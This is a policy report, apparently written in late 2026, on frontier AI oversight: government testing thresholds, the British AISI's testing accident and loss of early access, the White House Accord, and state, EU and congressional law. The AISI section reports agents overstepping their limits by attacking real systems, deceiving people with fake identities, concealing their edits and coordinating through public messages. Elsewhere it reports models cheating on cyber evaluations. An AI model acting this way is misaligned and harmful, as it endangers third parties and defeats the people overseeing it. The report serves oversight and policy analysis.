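The government's threshold has a clear advantage in that the person deciding whether a model is dangerous does not profit from selling it. It also places little burden on developers who cross it. If crossing it leads only to a closer look, and not to costly security work or a delayed product, officials can set it low and tolerate false alarms, much as regulators can use computing power as a first filter.

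The order provides for examining a model but, unlike an if-then commitment, does not name in advance the safeguard that a finding would trigger. In June, officials used their own judgement, first limiting OpenAI's customers and then lifting the limit, and they did not publish the findings behind either decision. Anthropic had also relied on its own judgement when it withheld Mythos Preview, but it published a long account of its concerns, and AISI published independent test results. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging whether the government was right about GPT-5.6.

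A secret threshold is also difficult to keep consistent. When Anthropic and Google changed their published thresholds, critics could compare the old and new wording and object. The NSA could raise or lower its threshold from one company's model to the next, and the company might not know. Developers also decide whether to come forward, so the threshold may never apply to a company that chooses not to.

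The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

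This would be an improvement, though it would take some time and money. Published criteria would let a hospital or a small software company see why it had not received a model, and would make favouritism easier to spot. The proposal would do less about safeguards, because assessors would still be testing how well a model can hack. For the government's threshold to work like a company's, someone would have to specify what a developer must have in place when its model crosses the threshold, and assign CAISI or another body to check.

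## The British institute's testing accident and loss of early access in 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. In late September, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Nobody has shown that the accident led to the loss of access, but both events raised the question of what terms a company should set when giving a government, particularly a foreign one, access to an unreleased model.

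### What the agents did

AISI was testing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, by comparing it with an older one. Its staff did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. They gave the models open internet access to download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests. Both choices were common in tests of this kind.

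According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions that went beyond their task, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These proportions are a poor guide to how often such actions would occur elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

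In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

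The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and had made a server carrying exploit code reachable from the internet. The server didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

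AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, when it saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day.

### Why it happened

AISI had given the agents a way onto the internet, so none had to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it ran. The task was also very hard. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which made the task wrongly appear impossible within the rules. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed.

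The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it included no instructions on how they could use the open internet. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. No one was monitoring the runs for this kind of behaviour as they happened, and it was AISI's general security monitoring that raised the alarm.

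AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and conceded that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Two of its own findings were reasons to revisit it. In April, AISI had reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name. On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, it published its finding that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts inside a test may well take them outside it, although neither result was enough to predict an attack on an open-source project.

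It is less clear what the accident revealed about the models. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that everything was part of a fictional exercise. The institute published a fuller analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. By then it had also tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in simulations, where nobody could get hurt, and found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use.)

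### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. By 1 October it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also planned finer controls on what agents can reach from its cyber ranges, like those already in its other evaluations. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Finally, it reassessed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Staff were to limit in advance how far a model could get and check that it could solve the task by the intended route.

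AISI described all this as a first phase, and was able to resume most but not all of its evaluations. It had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. The audit is important because an agent's use of Tor set off the alarm in July, and an agent that did much the same thing over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed. AISI also intended to have METR review the incident independently, and in August the two were still working out the scope.

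The pause lasted about two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, but presumably did not run its riskiest cyber tests.

### What a company may ask of a government tester

Private testers had similar accidents that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because a private tester's misconfigured environment was connected to the internet. On 29 July, Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, told OpenAI that a model had attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of a fictional target.

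Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment should connect only to the model itself, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also let the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes outside its scope.

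Those demands are reasonable, and AISI's own changes largely match them. A company that lends a model with its protections removed shares responsibility for what the model does to third parties. Live monitoring would probably have ended the July runs much sooner, and an instruction to leave outside systems alone might have prevented some of the behaviour.

When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. This gives the company some influence over how a government tests its product. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do, and a low score benefits the company. But the company knows its model best and may be right that a particular test is too dangerous.

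It would probably be fairest to let the company set conditions on security but not on the substance of the tests. It could require isolation, live monitoring, a way to stop a run, prompt notice of any accident and an outside review afterwards. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about the accident, and OpenAI might have wanted to look for the same behaviour in its own systems. OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside testing, including how testers report incidents and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

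A company whose model is being tested should not be able to choose the tests, approve the findings or read the questions. AISI had already asked companies not to log its questions, so it makes sense for the tester to run the live monitor and keep the records, and for an independent reviewer to see those records if something goes wrong. Anthropic accepted something similar for its own three incidents when it signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information with METR.

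The companies' records also make it hard to argue that they should set the standard alone. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in its evaluations, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Anthropic says it also follows its new practices internally, as it should, but no one outside the company is required to confirm this.

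### The release of Mythos 5.1

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had resumed outside cyber evaluations. The next day it released Claude Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested. As with version 5, the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, was the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

The Financial Times first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called it the first major model that a company had kept from the institute before launch. That seems too broad, because by Google's own account AISI received Gemini 2.5 only after its public release in 2025. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed the pre-release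 tests of an Anthropic model.

AISI stood to lose extensive access to Anthropic's models and security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts Anthropic's description of the arrangement a year earlier. Government researchers had received models at several stages of development, in configurations that the public never saw, along with early safeguards, data about the classifiers and internal security information. Anthropic said it had changed its defences in response to their findings.

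Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out. One possible reason is the July accident, in which an earlier Mythos model took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. AISI had not finished its repairs by 1 September, so a cautious developer might have preferred to wait. But there is no direct evidence for this explanation. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, although its own model had played a smaller part in the accident.

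American policy is a more likely explanation. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The Financial Times also reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that British officials feared a broader turn to protectionism among American AI companies.

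The British government avoided a public dispute. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of Astra. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He added that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, American tests would not fully replace British ones.

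### The White House's request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and what followed. Politico cited an unnamed senior American official, who said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carries Reuters' account, which gives the same security reason.

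The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. It is unclear from these accounts whether the request came before Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, or whether OpenAI withheld anything. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Mythos 5.1 decision as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but the accounts identify no other model.

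The table separates what people confirmed openly from what rests on other evidence.

| Claim | Confirmed openly by | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first | Anthropic | None needed |
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| The White House asked companies to hold new models from AISI | No named official | Unnamed American official, in Politico, and unnamed British official, to Bloomberg |
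| The White House reversed the request | No American official or developer | The Telegraph's report of 11 October |

The stated reason is plausible for models that are very good at finding software flaws, because a government would want to repair its own systems before others get such a model. But it is a weaker reason for denying early access to a close ally's testing institute than to a commercial customer. AISI's accident would have given American officials a more specific argument, because the agents had misused GitHub, an American service, but the official's reported remarks did not mention the accident.

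The claim that this had always been American policy is also hard to check. AISI had tested Astra only weeks earlier. According to Quartz (2026), both the US government and AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. The policy might have existed if the Americans had tested first each time, but in those cases AISI still tested the models before release.

The order of testing matters because time is short. If American officials used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and AISI had to wait for them to finish, it could start testing no earlier than the day the developer's trusted partners received the model.

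On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the newspaper's account that AISI again had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters based a story on the same report, which the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but got no immediate reply from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

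Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it may have been longer or shorter. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, because the model had been out for 40 days by 11 October, and the reports don't establish whether AISI then received it.

### The argument over a legal right to test

The British government defends voluntary testing mainly by arguing that it works. AISI had examined most of the leading American models before their release, and it regained access after the September dispute without a new law. Supporters can add that companies such as Anthropic had shared far more than a law would probably require. A company compelled by law might hand over a finished model and answer only the questions it had to.

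Critics argue that AISI's access depends on decisions it can't influence. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety tests mandatory. The Commons committee sided with such critics in November, and the way the dispute ended also supports them. If the Telegraph is right, Britain recovered its access because a minister privately persuaded a foreign government, which could change its mind again.

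A British law would have a clear advantage when a company is slow or reluctant. Parliament could, for example, require developers to give AISI a model some weeks before offering it to the British public. Such a rule would probably have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would have needed careful drafting to cover Mythos 5.1, which was not offered in Britain. The law could give AISI access to the underlying model of any product sold in the country. This would cover Mythos 5.1 because it has the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.1.

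The rule would be much less useful if the US government objected. If the Commerce Department barred AISI from a model, as it had barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, while British law required access, the developer could hardly obey both. It could stop selling the model in Britain, a far smaller market than the United States. British businesses would lose the product, and AISI still wouldn't have tested it. Britain has more leverage over London-based Google DeepMind than over Anthropic or OpenAI, but DeepMind belongs to an American company.

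The European Union's experience is also discouraging. It has a binding AI law, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is loose because ENISA does not enforce the AI law on developers, but it suggests that a government can have legal authority over AI companies and still wait for their most sensitive models.

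Some Americans would probably see a British right of access as a provocation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Foreign institutes that depend on early access can then seem to be trying to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's difficulty in getting access on its regulation of online speech.

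A statutory right would therefore be more useful against a reluctant company than against a determined American government. To guard against another White House request, Britain would also need an agreement with Washington, perhaps for both countries to test models at the same time. AISI and CAISI did this in 2024, and in 2026 they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Joint tests would let American officials see a new model as early as they wanted without making AISI wait. Any British law would also have to deal with accidents. Anthropic could pause outside tests in August because they were voluntary, and a developer should still be able to ask for a pause under a new law if a tester's systems are unsafe.

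In October, ministers announced plans for stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to apply them to operators of critical infrastructure through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) also describes plans for new incident response. The amendments would help the government learn about attacks but would not give AISI a right to test a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that such a right would still require legislation.

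They think AISI should prepare to rely less on early access. It could support British firms that test and certify AI systems, with Inspect, its free evaluation software, as a common standard. Other institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect. AISI could also concentrate on neglected research, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. It would be a more credible broker in this research because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Much of this work would be useful whatever the US government decides, but British firms would still need access from American developers to test their unreleased models.

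## The White House Accord of 2026 and the laws that bind developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed the White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments.

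The accord followed a series of AI accidents over the summer. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other people's systems, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Trump said that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves.

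### Four layers of control

The accord's text takes up one page and the signatures another. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of "controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as the company intends, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover a period that outside testers don't see when they test a nearly finished model.

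In the second layer, each company gives an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and any problems are fixed. In the third layer, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. Auditing and evaluating are different jobs, but a company can apparently satisfy the accord with either.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and must make sure the company deals with their findings. This could give worried staff a way to raise concerns without going through the executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside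 systems. A committee that had received those warnings might have acted on them, if its members were free to disagree with management. That freedom varies between companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

The accord contains no capability threshold. It does not require a company to add a safeguard, delay a release or stop training when a model reaches a particular level of ability, so in this respect it is weaker than the commitments the companies made at Seoul. It also gives no role to CAISI or any other government institute, and sets no penalty.

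Existing law might still apply to a company that broke its word. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company whose public promises mislead consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. But the accord calls only for "robust" controls, a standard nobody has defined, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company's controls fell short.

### Arguments over self-policing

The accord's supporters can point to its speed. Within ten weeks of signing it, the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Illinois, the first state to require audits of AI developers, enacted its law in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028.

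Supporters also think the companies should be responsible for safety. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised them for "accepting responsibility". A serious argument for this view is that a developer sees problems first and can fix them without waiting for permission, while government approval might give the developer an excuse if something goes wrong. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety methods. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

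Critics object that nobody enforces the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes two of them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" when models keep improving and the consequences of hacking incidents keep growing. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He thinks the race drives developers to make unsafe decisions and the American public suffers the consequences.

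Much of the accord is also not new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the leading laboratories already have controls of the kind described in the first layer, and that these sometimes fail. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had first got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A promise to have controls adds little in such a case, so the accord's value depends mostly on its third layer, the promise to let an outsider look for faulty controls.

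Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, called it only "a start" and said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

### The task force and its deadlines

Trump assigned follow-up on the accord to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

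Another member, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, which led to the task force's first official action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders then warned all developers that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". They did not name a punishment, but after the export controls of June, developers had reason to think the government might act.

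On 3 December, the six companies and the task force agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
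| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. But they are voluntary, and they concern appointments and meetings more than results. The accord sets no date for an auditor to finish its work. The standards that auditors might be expected to apply are due a month after the deadline for naming auditors.

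### Private auditors and government testers

If the companies keep to this schedule, private auditors will do some of the checking that governments founded their institutes to do, and may do part of it better. The accord's third layer should catch failures like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's use of its weapons classifiers. An auditor with a list of every system that was supposed to have the classifiers could have found that gap, while an institute testing the public product could not have.

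Diplomacy is also less likely to disrupt private audits. AISI lost early access to some American models in the autumn of 2026 because it belongs to a foreign government. An American audit firm would not have lost access for that reason.

The main weakness of a private auditor is that the company chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave their best grades to many that later failed. The accord requires the auditor to be independent but doesn't specify how a company picks one, what records the auditor may see, or whether the auditor can publish its findings. A company could comply without accepting any of the conditions for outside evaluators that researchers proposed in their open letter the same month.

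METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a private body can criticise a developer in public and still get access. METR could publish its objections because Anthropic had agreed to it, but an auditor with a stricter contract might be allowed to share the same objections only with the board.

Private auditors also lack the government's secret information about weapons and hacking. They can check whether a classifier is running, but are less able to judge whether the answers it lets through would help someone make a weapon. Their audits therefore work better as a supplement to government testing than as a replacement. The accord does not combine audits with government testing, and it does not stop a company from citing an audit as a reason to give an institute less access.

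### Who will write the standards

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so the audit is only as demanding as the company's own standard. If a company designed a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests, and it did, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter worked.

American financial reporting avoids this by splitting the work. A private board writes the accounting standards, audit firms check companies' accounts against them, and a separate body inspects the audit firms. Congress created that body in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies showed that auditors could not be left to supervise themselves. In AI, the six companies may end up writing the standards, choosing the auditors and judging the quality of the audits.

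The companies have already agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices as models improve. Their engineers know more about the controls than almost anyone else, and one shared standard would be better than six separate ones. However, a group that works by agreement tends to settle on what its least willing member will accept. The December deadlines don't require a shared standard, because the minimum standards due in January are internal to each company.

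A private standard for AI safety audits already exists. The startup AIUC released it in 2025, written with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American businesses, and auditors could start using it immediately. But business customers presumably care more about whether a product is safe for them to use than about whether it could help someone else attack a power grid.

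AISI offered another starting point in October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which lists the practices it considers most urgent. AISI has tested dozens of frontier models, and it is more disinterested than the developers or their customers because it sells nothing to the developers. Auditors could use its list as criteria without waiting for a new law. But AISI says it is not seeking to mandate anything, so companies are free to ignore the list or adopt only the parts they already follow. The White House may also be reluctant to have American companies measured against a British standard, particularly after the dispute over early access.

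The regular meetings could also grow into a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry makes and enforces its own rules. American stockbrokers have one called FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel violators. FINRA works because brokers generally have to belong to it to do business with the public, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI version without those two features would have trouble disciplining a large member, which could leave. The accord sets up no such body. If the task force wanted one with real power, it would probably have to ask Congress, though Clayton's working group could at least publish a common standard and ask all six companies to use it.

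### Laws in force and on the way

Developers already have legal duties, mostly under state and European law. The main difference from the accord is that a public authority can punish a company for breaching these duties.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains which thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk, protect model weights and use outside assessors. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and states how far outsiders took part. They must tell California's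 emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not require audits or give any government body the right to test models.

SB 53 therefore legally requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but generally allows it to weaken that framework if it explains why. Anthropic could still have rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and California could not have ordered it to keep its promise to pause.

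New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act puts a new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. Registration had opened by November 2026, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Like California, New York relies on disclosure and does not require an annual independent audit.

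Illinois's SB 315, a similar law on frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster identified it as the first state law to do so. The requirement overlaps with the accord's third layer, and the two could reinforce each other. Companies that hire auditors this winter will have a year to learn how such audits work before the law requires them, and large developers will still need audits if they later abandon the accord.

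The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it is released. The developer also brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the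 Act.

European law is also the only one of the four that gives a public authority the right to examine a model. The Commission may demand access to a model, including through its source code, and may appoint independent experts to test it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. However, the Commission needs staff and secure facilities to use its right to examine models, and it can't test a model that a company keeps out of Europe as easily as one that the company sells there.

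None of these laws sets a capability threshold of its own. The European code comes closest, because a signatory has to define levels of risk based on what its models can do. Those levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the current model has not reached. This is stricter than using a vague phrase such as "significant help", but the developer still chooses the levels.

### The bills before Congress

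Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, listed three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models. Its full title also mentions "independent evaluation", transparency and reporting. The 22 July text lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the member introducing it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since proposed a revised version that sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator under that version could examine a model and block it in an extreme case,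 but would have fewer requirements to enforce against a company before then.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. At present, Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing, and a developer may release a model unless the government finds some other way to stop it. The act would also give the government's testers a power they have never had, since a developer that refused them access could not expect approval.

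The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal controls as well as finished models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, which is close to what Pascal wants. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, about a year and a half after the companies have promised to hire their auditors.

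A House committee had backed the narrower bill to write CAISI into law in June. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself require developers to hand over models.

None of the three major proposals had become law by 4 December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its supporters can introduce it again in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. The companies agreed in the accord that it "may make sense to codify" its steps over time, but on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him.

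## Checking one company commitment, step by step

Suppose a company promises that "if our model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, safeguards will be in place before release". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a very similar promise as its example of an if-then commitment. To verify the company's promise, a government body would have to check six claims.

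| Claim | Main evidence | Access needed | Do institutes have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran the right tests | A test plan written before the results, with reasons for each test | Internal documents, and secret knowledge about weapons | They can draw on the secret knowledge, but nothing public guarantees them the documents |
| Elicitation was strong enough | Records of every method the testers tried, and the institute's own attempts | A version that doesn't refuse, permission to train it further, and several weeks | Often the version, but sometimes for less than a week |
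| The company read the result against the threshold as written | The framework in force at the time, the pass marks and the written decision | Internal documents and interviews | Not routinely |
| The safeguards exist and work | Attacks on the filters, a list of every route to the model, and a security inspection | The final filters, their records and the company's premises | The filters, by consent, but no institute has announced an inspection |
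| The tested model is the released one | Both versions' answers to the same questions | The public product, and answers saved from the earlier test | Yes, for most products |
| The safeguards covered internal use | A list of internal models, their users and what the monitors recorded | Roughly what an employee can see | No public example |

A company can keep this promise by releasing a model that is below the threshold, or by having the safeguards ready at release, whether or not the model has crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI took the second approach in their first cases in 2025. A checker who finds strong safeguards can spend less time assessing what the model can do. A company that releases a model without them needs solid evidence that the model can't give the help, which is much harder to produce.

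### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The company may also give them a version without the training that makes it refuse, or let them switch off its filters. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. White-box access opens up all the model's internal calculations and its filters, so that evaluators can test them separately. A company can provide much of this through a controlled interface, without the weights leaving its servers.

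Evaluators also need information, such as how the company ran its own tests, and enough time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

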